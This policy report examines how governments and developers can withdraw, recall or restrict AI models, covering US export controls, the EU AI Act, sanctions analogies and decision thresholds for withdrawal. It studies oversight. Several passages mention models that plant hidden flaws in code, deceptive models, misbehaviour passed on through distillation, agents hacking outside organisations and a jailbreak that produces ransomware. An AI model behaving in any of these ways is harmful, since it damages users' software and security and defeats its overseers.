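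A withdrawal gains less time the later it comes. Suppose open-weight models take six and a half months to match a new closed model at hacking. If the developer discovers a danger two weeks after release and withdraws the model, nobody can download an equally capable one for about six months. If the developer takes five months to discover the danger, the withdrawal gains only six weeks. This assumes that open-weight developers don't slow down, which they might if the withdrawn model had been helping to train theirs.

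Six months could still be valuable, because software companies can repair many vulnerabilities in that time and a government can warn hospitals and power companies about what is coming. But when the equivalent open-weight model arrives, its users will be able to remove any classifier, and nobody will be able to withdraw the model.

### What a withdrawn hosted model leaves behind

Withdrawing a hosted model also leaves other people with everything it has already produced. Some of this output loses its value with time. A vulnerability that the model found for an attacker, for example, is useful only until the software's maker fixes it. Stored prompts can help the developer identify the affected makers, and warning them may do more good than withdrawing the model. The developer should probably also let trusted defenders use the model a while longer, because they may need it to find the same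 vulnerabilities.

Code lasts much longer, but most code from a withdrawn model is harmless and can stay where it is. It becomes a serious problem if the developer withdrew the model for writing hidden flaws into people's software. Somebody would then have to find that code, which would be hard because many companies don't record which model wrote which lines. They would also have to check it without the withdrawn model, which would otherwise be the best suited to review the code but could no longer be trusted.

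The models that are most awkward to deal with after a withdrawal are smaller ones that other developers have distilled from the withdrawn model's answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 example instructions and answers for less than $500. They then spent under $100 training the smallest LLaMA model on them. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in short conversations. Stanford soon took down its public demonstration, partly because Alpaca made things up, but left the examples online. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but people can still train models on its answers.

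Early imitations like Alpaca were weaker than they looked. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that such models picked up the style of ChatGPT's answers but hardly improved on tests of knowledge. Distillation works better when the small model is trained on the strong model's written reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. One with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%.

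Anthropic said that campaigns by DeepSeek and others had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used for its small models. Each exchange was probably less useful than one of DeepSeek's examples, since Anthropic doesn't normally show users Claude's full reasoning. But Anthropic could not get the exchanges back by withdrawing every model involved.

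Distillation can also pass on faults that nobody can see in the data. In 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model trained to behave badly passed on its behaviour in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. The risk is therefore fairly low for a rival that trains its own model on Claude's answers, but higher for a developer that trains its next model on the last one's output. If that developer withdraws a model for being deceptive, it may also have to check the models trained on its output.

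### Hosts and hardware

Even where nobody can recall a copy, making it harder to use can reduce the harm. Deposits in Tornado Cash fell by about three-quarters after the sanctions, although the program worked as well as before. Large AI models should be easier to restrict than Tornado Cash because they need expensive machines.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, so anyone can keep a copy. But to run the model at a reasonable speed, the owner must hold all of it in the memory of AI chips. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Kimi K3 would need two. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore pay a company to run it for them.

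These hosts have offices, bank accounts and lawyers, and they would respond to a legal threat much as Slack and Adobe did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the summer of 2026 open-weight models could, for the first time, do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. As more businesses come to rely on these models through hosts, an order to the hosts would affect more people. If the aim is to stop a popular model from giving teenagers dangerous advice, such an order may work nearly as well as a recall.

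Getting hosts to drop a model works less well against a determined customer. If nine hosts out of ten drop it, the customer can go to the tenth, just as Tornado Cash's users waited for Titan. The tenth may be in a country that doesn't recognise the order. The customer can also rent bare machines and load the weights without telling the owner which model they are. At $3 an hour per chip, sixteen chips would cost about $8,000 a week. That would deter most amateurs, but not a gang that expects to extort millions.

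Smaller models weaken the hosts' position further. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes when stored in the same compact way and runs on a single good gaming graphics card. A government can pressure the companies that run the largest open-weight models, but once someone has distilled the dangerous ability into a model this small, there may be no company to pressure.

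## Legal powers, notice periods and fallback plans

A developer can withdraw its own hosted model at any time, but a government needs a law that lets it order a withdrawal. At the end of 2026, the EU had a law designed for this purpose. The United States used an export law to force a leading model off the market in June 2026.

### US export control

Lutnick's June order to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual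 basis for concern about that risk, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on these grounds.

The department has regularly sent private letters like this one to chip companies about particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But treating a user's access to a model as an export was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

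Congress may settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill had passed the House but not the Senate when IAPS, a think tank, compared the two versions in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. IAPS concludes that the House version could give the Bureau clear authority over access to American AI models, because it seems to cover any software that people use over the internet. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this authority today.

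No court has ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit might have had a reasonable chance, because what counts as an export is disputed and Harvard Law Review identifies an exception for widely disseminated software that Anthropic could plausibly have used. But Congress has exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the government exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. Such arguments can succeed. In August a judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by blacklisting it, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check", according to Axios'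 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The government says it would use the power again. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Under that process, developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler also said the June letter rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

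Even if the courts accept it, export control is a poor tool for withdrawing a dangerous model, because it would become less effective as developers got better at complying. A developer that had learned to check its users' nationality could obey the June letter and still leave the model running for every American.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion.

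The Act uses "withdraw" more narrowly than this report does. Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means keeping it from reaching the market, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for people who already have it. If the same meanings apply to models, the Commission would have to ask for a recall to cut off existing customers. A provider that hosts its model could comply by blocking access from Europe, but one that has released the weights could only stop distributing them, because it could not disable copies already downloaded.

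The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then request measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall. The Commission could perhaps skip the evaluation in an emergency, though a provider's lawyers would probably argue that a recall without one was neither necessary nor appropriate.

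The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers used when dialogue is not enough. Providers can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can close the matter without a recall if it makes them binding.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's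 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Some lawyers told reporters that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. That objection would be much weaker for a model that customers already use.

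By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had asked anyone to withdraw or recall a model. It had spent over three months gathering information, whereas the US government went from Amazon's warning to an order in about a day. Taking longer can help, since the Commission might have discovered in June that other models could do the same things. But the delay would be a serious weakness if a model were helping someone make a pathogen. The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report recommending that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

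European authorities have taken chatbots away from users only under privacy law, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. A national data protection authority can act within days, but only if there is a privacy violation, and a model that designs pathogens might comply with privacy law.

### Plans and reports in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official the power to order a model off the market. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that the law protects whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that lawmakers intended "to create more transparency"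 and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the models they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Lawyers' summaries of the two laws mention no power to order a withdrawal. However, a state could learn about a danger before anyone else and pass the report to the federal government, which would have to decide whether export controls suited the case.

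### What developers have promised

The clearest promise about models already in use comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories promise that if a model's risks become unacceptable, they will restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary", or add safeguards and assess the risk again. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and Meta has not, according to Christoph. The signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the promise's strength depends heavily on whether the AI Office checks them.

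The companies' frameworks mostly concern the decision to release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also most detailed about approving a release, though it allows for changes to safeguards afterwards.

Anthropic once had a more explicit rule for models that turned out to be more dangerous than their safeguards allowed for. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if interim measures were not enough, the company would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so the older wording is not a reliable guide to what it would do now.

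Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which suits a commercial retirement but not an emergency. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken withdrawal easier to undo, but Anthropic still has to guard them against theft, even when nobody may use the model.

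### How the US Treasury softens a cutoff

The US Treasury has spent decades working out how to sanction someone while limiting the harm to people who deal with them. It mainly does this with general licences, which let anyone who meets the conditions carry out transactions that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, OFAC imposed sanctions on several large Russian banks and published general licences with them. General License 6 allowed trade in food and medicine. General License 8 let companies keep paying for energy through some of the sanctioned banks, because Europe still relied on Russian gas to heat homes. OFAC initially issued the energy licence for four months but kept renewing it until March 2025.

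OFAC has also exempted personal communication. On 30 May 2013, two weeks before Iran's presidential election, it issued General License D, which allowed Americans to supply Iranians with phones, laptops and messaging software. OFAC reasoned that these helped ordinary people more than they helped the government.

A wind-down period gives firms time to end a business relationship in an orderly way. When OFAC sanctioned the Russian aluminium company Rusal on 6 April 2018, it first gave customers until 5 June to end their dealings. Aluminium prices soared because Rusal was one of the world's largest producers. Within weeks OFAC moved the deadline to October. It extended the deadline several more times, then lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Rusal's controlling shareholder, Oleg Deripaska, had agreed to reduce his stake. The extensions protected factories in Europe and America, but they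 also showed that the US government could not tolerate the full effects of its order.

Suppliers may still withdraw service immediately, as Microsoft did with Amsterdam Trade Bank. An exemption works only if suppliers trust it enough to use it. In 2019, Human Rights Watch described banks refusing to handle payments for medicine in Iran, even though US sanctions exempted medicine.

The closest AI equivalent of a general licence would be a standing rule that lets certain uses, such as summarising patient notes in a hospital, continue for a limited time after a withdrawal. The June 2026 exemption for Mythos 5's trusted partners was narrower, because the government had to approve the organisations first. A developer could also offer a wind-down period for records alone, letting customers download their files and conversation histories after the model stops. This would spare customers some of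 the trouble that Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees had, and it would seldom make the model more dangerous.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues think developers should do most of this work before anything goes wrong. A developer would first write down which threats would justify restricting a model and what evidence would trigger action. In their example, the threat is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or something harmless that requires the same abilities to design. Once it has that evidence, the developer calls an emergency meeting, leaves only safety-critical customers on the model, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem.

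The developer would also agree on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, with customers whose loss of service could hurt people. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require these plans and to include a clause that protects the developer when it restricts the model. They add that for decisions as dangerous as launching a nuclear weapon, it is better not to use AI at all than to rely on a fallback.

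Somebody also needs the authority to act. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon has let customer-service staff take a faulty product off sale. O'Brien and colleagues suggest developers consider sharing the power to restrict a model in this way. Restarting can require more people than stopping. During the Covid-19 vaccine trials, companies paused when a participant fell ill, and an independent board investigated before regulators let them continue. Developers also need to train staff in the response plan, including for dangers nobody has listed.

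The public record suggests that developers have adopted these steps unevenly.

| Preparation step | What leading developers have done |
|---|---|
| Triggers set in advance | Published capability thresholds, used mainly for decisions about release |
| Contract terms | Commercial terms generally let the developer suspend service for legal or security reasons |
| Lists of safety-critical customers | Anthropic had approved partners for Mythos 5, chosen for their work on cyber defence; no developer is known to have published criteria for customers who would be harmed by losing a model |
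| Tested fallbacks | Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8; other arrangements are mostly left to customers |
| Drills | No developer is known to have published the results of a full withdrawal drill |

Developers may do more in private, especially for hospitals and power companies with good lawyers, but the steps they have clearly taken mostly protect the developers. A list of customers who can't safely lose a model is tedious to compile and hard to keep up to date, and it may not bring in any revenue.

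### How much notice to give

Notice protects people who depend on a model, but it also leaves the model running and lets anyone misusing it know how long they have to finish. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June 2026.

Each extra day of notice is worth giving only while it helps customers more than it is expected to harm everyone else. The help shrinks as customers finish switching, and the harm may grow as misusers hurry. Suppose 100 customers each gain 10 from another day to prepare, and half of those still preparing finish each day. Misuse is expected to do 200 of harm on the first day and 20% more each day after that. For the last column, suppose also that the developer can prevent 90% of the misuse by first cutting off accounts with unverified owners.

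| Day of notice | Gain to customers | Expected harm if all accounts stay on | Expected harm if unverified accounts go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 500 | 240 | 24 |
| 3 | 250 | 288 | 29 |
| 4 | 125 | 346 | 35 |
| 5 | 63 | 415 | 41 |
| 6 | 31 | 498 | 50 |

If every account stays active during the notice period, the developer should give two days' notice. If it cuts off the unverified accounts first, it can give the rest five days. If the misuse were ten times as harmful, the developer could not justify giving notice to every account, but it could still give verified customers two days.

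Sanctions also treat targets and bystanders differently. OFAC freezes a target's property at once but gives the target's business partners time to end their dealings. A developer can do something similar only when it can tell the two groups apart.

These numbers are invented. In practice, a developer can estimate what a delay costs its customers but may have no idea whether the expected harm is 200 or 200,000. It will also hear from its customers but not from the people it might be saving.

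### A staged withdrawal

Suppose a developer has sold a model for a year when it confirms that a jailbreak can make the model write working ransomware. The developer's previous model is too weak at hacking for the jailbreak to matter. The developer's customers include a hospital that uses the current model to summarise patient notes, a software firm that has built it into a programming assistant, and an anonymous account paid for with a prepaid card.

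The developer moves the anonymous account to the previous model immediately and without warning. It keeps the account's recent prompts in case they show that someone was preparing an attack. The owner may be a student who values privacy, so the developer offers to review the decision if the owner proves who they are. It doesn't announce the change publicly until it has moved all such accounts, because the news would lead people to look for the jailbreak.

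The software firm is a trustworthy customer, but it can't keep the model either, because its programming assistant passes on coding requests from thousands of people whom the developer has never checked. The developer phones the firm and switches it to the previous model within the hour. If the firm tested that fallback in advance, its users notice worse suggestions. Otherwise, some of its features break and its engineers have to fix them urgently. The developer tells the firm that there is a security problem but not how the jailbreak works.

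The hospital keeps the model for three days. It agreed to this in its contract and has practised with the previous model, but its doctors want to check a sample of the new summaries before they rely on them. In the meantime, the developer accepts requests only from the hospital's own system, limits their number and blocks any answer that contains code. On Thursday morning, the developer turns the model off for the hospital too. If the checks have gone badly, staff go back to reading the notes themselves.

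The hospital's exemption carries some risk, because an attacker who can no longer use an anonymous account may try to break into the hospital's. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company considers leaving approved customers on a compromised model but decides to shut it down for everyone because attackers could hack into the approved accounts. In the hospital's case, the block on code makes a stolen account much less useful, so three days may be reasonable. The developer should end the exemption early if it sees unusual activity on the account.

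The order would be different if the developer discovered that the model was leaving drug allergies out of patient summaries. The hospital should then lose access first, within minutes, even if it had no fallback except its own staff. The software firm could probably have a week, and so could the anonymous account, unless its owner was also summarising medical records, which the developer might have no way to know.

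## When a threat to withdraw an AI model is credible

A threat to withdraw an AI model is credible if others expect the withdrawal to happen once the stated condition is met. A government threatens withdrawal when it tells a developer to repair a safeguard or take the model down. A developer does so when it announces it will stop selling a model if tests reveal a certain danger. Developers prefer to call this a commitment, but customers, rivals and regulators still have to decide whether to believe it.

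People believe a threat to withdraw a model mostly if they expect the developer or government to want to carry it out when the time comes. The developer of a hosted model could switch it off this afternoon, but few people plan for that because the developer would lose money and gain nothing.

### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Suppose that a model, if it stays available, has a chance p of causing harm of size h. Withdrawing it removes a share r of that harm and costs c. Someone who cares equally about everyone affected should withdraw the model if:

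p·h·r > c

Withdrawal is worthwhile if p exceeds c/(h·r). For example, using invented numbers, a wave of ransomware attacks might do $10 billion of harm. Soon after release, few customers depend on the model, so withdrawal costs $0.2 billion. Few people have saved its output or can get the same help elsewhere, so withdrawal removes 80% of the harm. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 2.5%.

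After wide adoption, withdrawal costs $2 billion. It removes only 30% of the harm, because rivals have caught up and nobody can recall the copies and code that people already have. The chance of harm now has to exceed 67% for withdrawal to be worth the cost.

A developer deciding for itself will set a higher threshold for withdrawing a model, because most of the harm falls on others. A hospital hit by ransomware may never find out which model wrote it. If the developer bears all the losses from withdrawal but only a fifth of the harm from keeping the model available, its threshold will be five times as high as if it bore all the harm.

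| Situation | Cost of withdrawal | Share of harm removed | Threshold if all the harm counts | Threshold for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after release | $0.2bn | 80% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| After wide adoption | $2bn | 30% | 67% | Over 100% |
| After wide adoption, with tested fallbacks | $0.5bn | 30% | 17% | 83% |
| After wide adoption, with harm of $100bn | $2bn | 30% | 6.7% | 33% |

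If the threshold is over 100%, the developer won't withdraw the model even when the harm is certain, unless somebody forces it to. Tested fallbacks lower the threshold a good deal. A much larger harm also justifies a late withdrawal, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the harm would be $1 trillion, withdrawing the model after wide adoption is worthwhile once the chance of harm reaches about 0.7%. A developer with only $100 billion to lose would wait until the chance reached 6.7%.

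A fine can make up some of the difference. If the chance of the $10 billion harm is 70%, a late withdrawal is just worth it for society as a whole. But the developer would spend $2 billion to avoid an expected $0.42 billion of its own losses, so it would withdraw the model only if it otherwise faced a fine of at least $1.58 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, reaches that amount only if the developer's turnover is at least about $53 billion. Criminal penalties, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic also threatened, are harder to treat as a business expense.

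### Why threats often work better than sanctions

Governments that use sanctions also have to threaten something that would hurt themselves. Drezner (2003) describes the usual sequence in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. A government threatens to stop some trade unless another country changes a policy. If the target refuses, the government either imposes the sanctions or backs down.

Sanctions cost both sides money, so if each side knew exactly what the other would do, every threat would succeed and no government would ever impose sanctions. A target that would rather give in than suffer the sanctions would give in as soon as it was threatened, and a government that expected the target to hold out would not make the threat.

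Governments impose sanctions partly because the target doesn't know how determined they are, and both sides have an incentive to bluff. The two sides may also distrust each other's promises, or the demand may leave no room for compromise.

To test the theory, Drezner collected 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. He counted a case as a success only if the target made a significant concession and carried it out.

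| Dispute | Cases that ended with a threat | Success rate | Cases in which the US imposed sanctions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The best-known collection of sanctions cases at the time put the success rate at 34%, but only five of its 116 cases ended at the threat stage. It left out many cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough.

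These figures don't mean that a threat is a stronger tool than the sanction behind it. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets and 60 give in. It then sanctions the other 40, and 10 of them give in. Threats seem to work 60% of the time and sanctions only 25%, but the 60 gave in because they expected sanctions. Sanctions succeeded less often because the government used them only on targets that had already refused.

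Some cases are missing. Drezner points out that a target may comply before anyone threatens it, which hides a success, and that a government may not bother with a threat it expects to fail, which hides a failure. He chose trade, labour and environmental disputes partly because American agencies have to announce their threats in those. In security disputes both sides often prefer secrecy. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was a security matter, and the public knows about the calls before the order only because people on both sides talked to reporters. Nobody can count the developers that have quietly changed a model after a similar call.

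*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) updated a larger dataset that covers threats as well as sanctions. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) used it to test why some threats succeed. Both threats and sanctions worked much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. Threats gained an advantage over sanctions when the two countries had close alliance ties, which the study uses as a sign that the target can judge the other side's determination. Threats also did relatively better when the threatening government was a democracy, presumably because voters punish leaders who back down.

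Both measures are rough, because an ally may give in out of friendship and democracies may pick weaker targets. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues also warn that findings in this field vary with the statistical model and the choice of cases. But the results fit common sense. Walentek and colleagues cite another finding that does too, which is that a government with a record of empty threats gets less from its later sanctions.

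The June order seems to have worked where the threat of it had failed. Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials pressed it to, and it had some reason to doubt them, since no government was known to have used export controls this way. Once the order arrived, Anthropic complied within hours. Drezner relays a similar pattern from the environmental disputes, where many targets gave in within days of being sanctioned because they realised the United States had not been bluffing. The next developer to receive such a threat will probably take it more seriously.

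A threat to withdraw a model is useful only when the developer can fix the problem. A credible threat may lead the developer to repair a gap in a safeguard without any customer losing service. But if the model itself is deceptive and nobody knows how to retrain it, the developer can only withdraw it.

### What a developer loses by acting first

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons a developer might leave a dangerous model on the market. A withdrawal breaks customers' products and damages the developer's reputation. Sales stop, and some customers switch permanently to a competitor. Customers may also have a legal claim if their contracts don't allow the interruption. O'Brien and colleagues expect these pressures to grow as people use models for more sensitive work, until customers, shareholders and possibly regulators discourage a withdrawal.

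Rivals that don't follow take the cautious developer's customers, which raises the cost of withdrawing, and offer the same dangerous ability, which lowers the share of harm that the withdrawal removes. If every developer with an equally dangerous model withdrew it at the same time, after wide adoption, the cost to each might halve to $1 billion and the share of harm removed might rise to 80%. The developer's threshold would then fall from over 100% to about 63%.

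Competition can also rush developers into releasing a model. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a developer in a hurry will play down the risks and rely on correcting the model later. But a developer that releases a model too early, expecting to withdraw it if necessary, may no longer want to withdraw it a year later.

The paper suggests refunds to make withdrawal less painful, and says regulation or financial incentives may be needed to encourage shutdowns. It also suggests that some restrictions should start automatically when monitoring results cross a set threshold. An automatic rule prevents executives from putting off the decision when they have most to lose, although they can still change the rule beforehand. The rule also needs reliable monitoring, because a company would soon disable a system that shut down a popular model by mistake every month.

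### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt by a developer to bind itself in advance. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason not to stop alone. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

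In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies were still inconclusive by the time more powerful models had come out. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

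The ambiguity is a problem for governments too, because a promise to act if a model becomes dangerous is hard to enforce when experts can't agree whether it has. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company that slowed down alone on such ambiguous evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one now.

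Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The developer itself estimates p in the decision rule, so a harsh commitment gives it a reason to estimate low.

The February version kept a narrower promise about models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it can match them. A pause achieves the most and has the fewest drawbacks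 in these situations, because no reckless rival is close behind. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by late May.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between developers and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants to hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change before a crisis forced it to.

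Williams and Freund had never found the threat very credible. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones, and they thought a real pause was unlikely. They worry that the change makes a dangerous release more likely and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. Still, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

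The old promise had some effect while people believed it. Anthropic says it led the company to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the critics are probably right that the next promise will be less credible. The policy mostly covered training and release, before a model has customers. Keeping such a promise would be even harder once millions of people were using the model.

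### The case that June 2026 proved withdrawal works

In June, the government shut down a popular American product and the cloud companies cooperated, all within hours. Until then, it was reasonable to doubt that either would happen so quickly. Fable 5 came back after 18 days with an extra safeguard, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models. If developers now believe such threats, the government may seldom have to carry one out, and the shutdown will have been a small disruption for that result.

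Officials say they wanted to avoid the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that one told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." Under the decision rule, both sides could have acted reasonably. Suppose they agreed that there was a 5% chance of serious harm. The government should then order a withdrawal, because 5% is above the 2.5% threshold for a new model when all the harm counts, and the company should refuse to withdraw the model voluntarily, because its own threshold is 12.5%. In fact, they also disagreed about the evidence, and Anthropic seems to have put the risk from the jailbreak close to zero.

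However, the shutdown proved only that the government could stop access. A safety measure also has to reduce harm, and other models could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross that the order took the best models away from defenders, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If defenders lost more than attackers did, r was negative and the withdrawal increased the expected harm. Officials may have been more worried about what else the model could do, but they haven't published evidence that would settle this.

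### The case that only a new model can be stopped

Fable 5 was only three days old when it was suspended in June, and it had a ready fallback. Forrester warns that the next suspension may not come so soon after a launch. On this view, the June suspension was close to the easiest possible case and is a poor guide to withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks have used for two years.

The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude, even on its own schedule. A government in that position would hesitate to order an immediate withdrawal, and developers know it. Officials might instead announce a deadline, hear from everyone who couldn't meet it, and extend it, as the US Treasury repeatedly did for customers of the aluminium company Rusal. A developer with enough important customers could then treat the threat of withdrawal as a bluff.

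This argument is weaker when the harm is very large. If a widely used model were helping someone start a pandemic, the government would probably accept enormous disruption to stop it. Customers can also reduce the disruption by preparing for a withdrawal. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that companies should start planning for AI models to become unavailable.

Tested fallbacks lower the threshold in the table from 67% to 17%. But if the fallback is an equally dangerous foreign model that misusers can switch to just as easily, the withdrawal might remove only 10% of the harm, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

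This position fits the evidence better than the claim that the events of June settled the matter. But it is still partly a prediction, because no government is known to have tried to withdraw a leading model that people had depended on for years.

### The case against unpredictable use

A threat to withdraw a model makes its developer behave better only if good behaviour makes withdrawal less likely. Suppose losing the model would cost a developer $2 billion and better safeguards cost $0.5 billion. If the government withdraws the models of 40% of careless developers and 2% of careful ones, the safeguards reduce the developer's expected loss by $0.76 billion, so they are worth buying. If officials also act on rumours and grudges, and withdraw the models of 30% of careful developers, the safeguards reduce the expected loss by only $0.2 billion, which is less than they cost. The government then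 withdraws more models, while developers have less reason to invest in safety.

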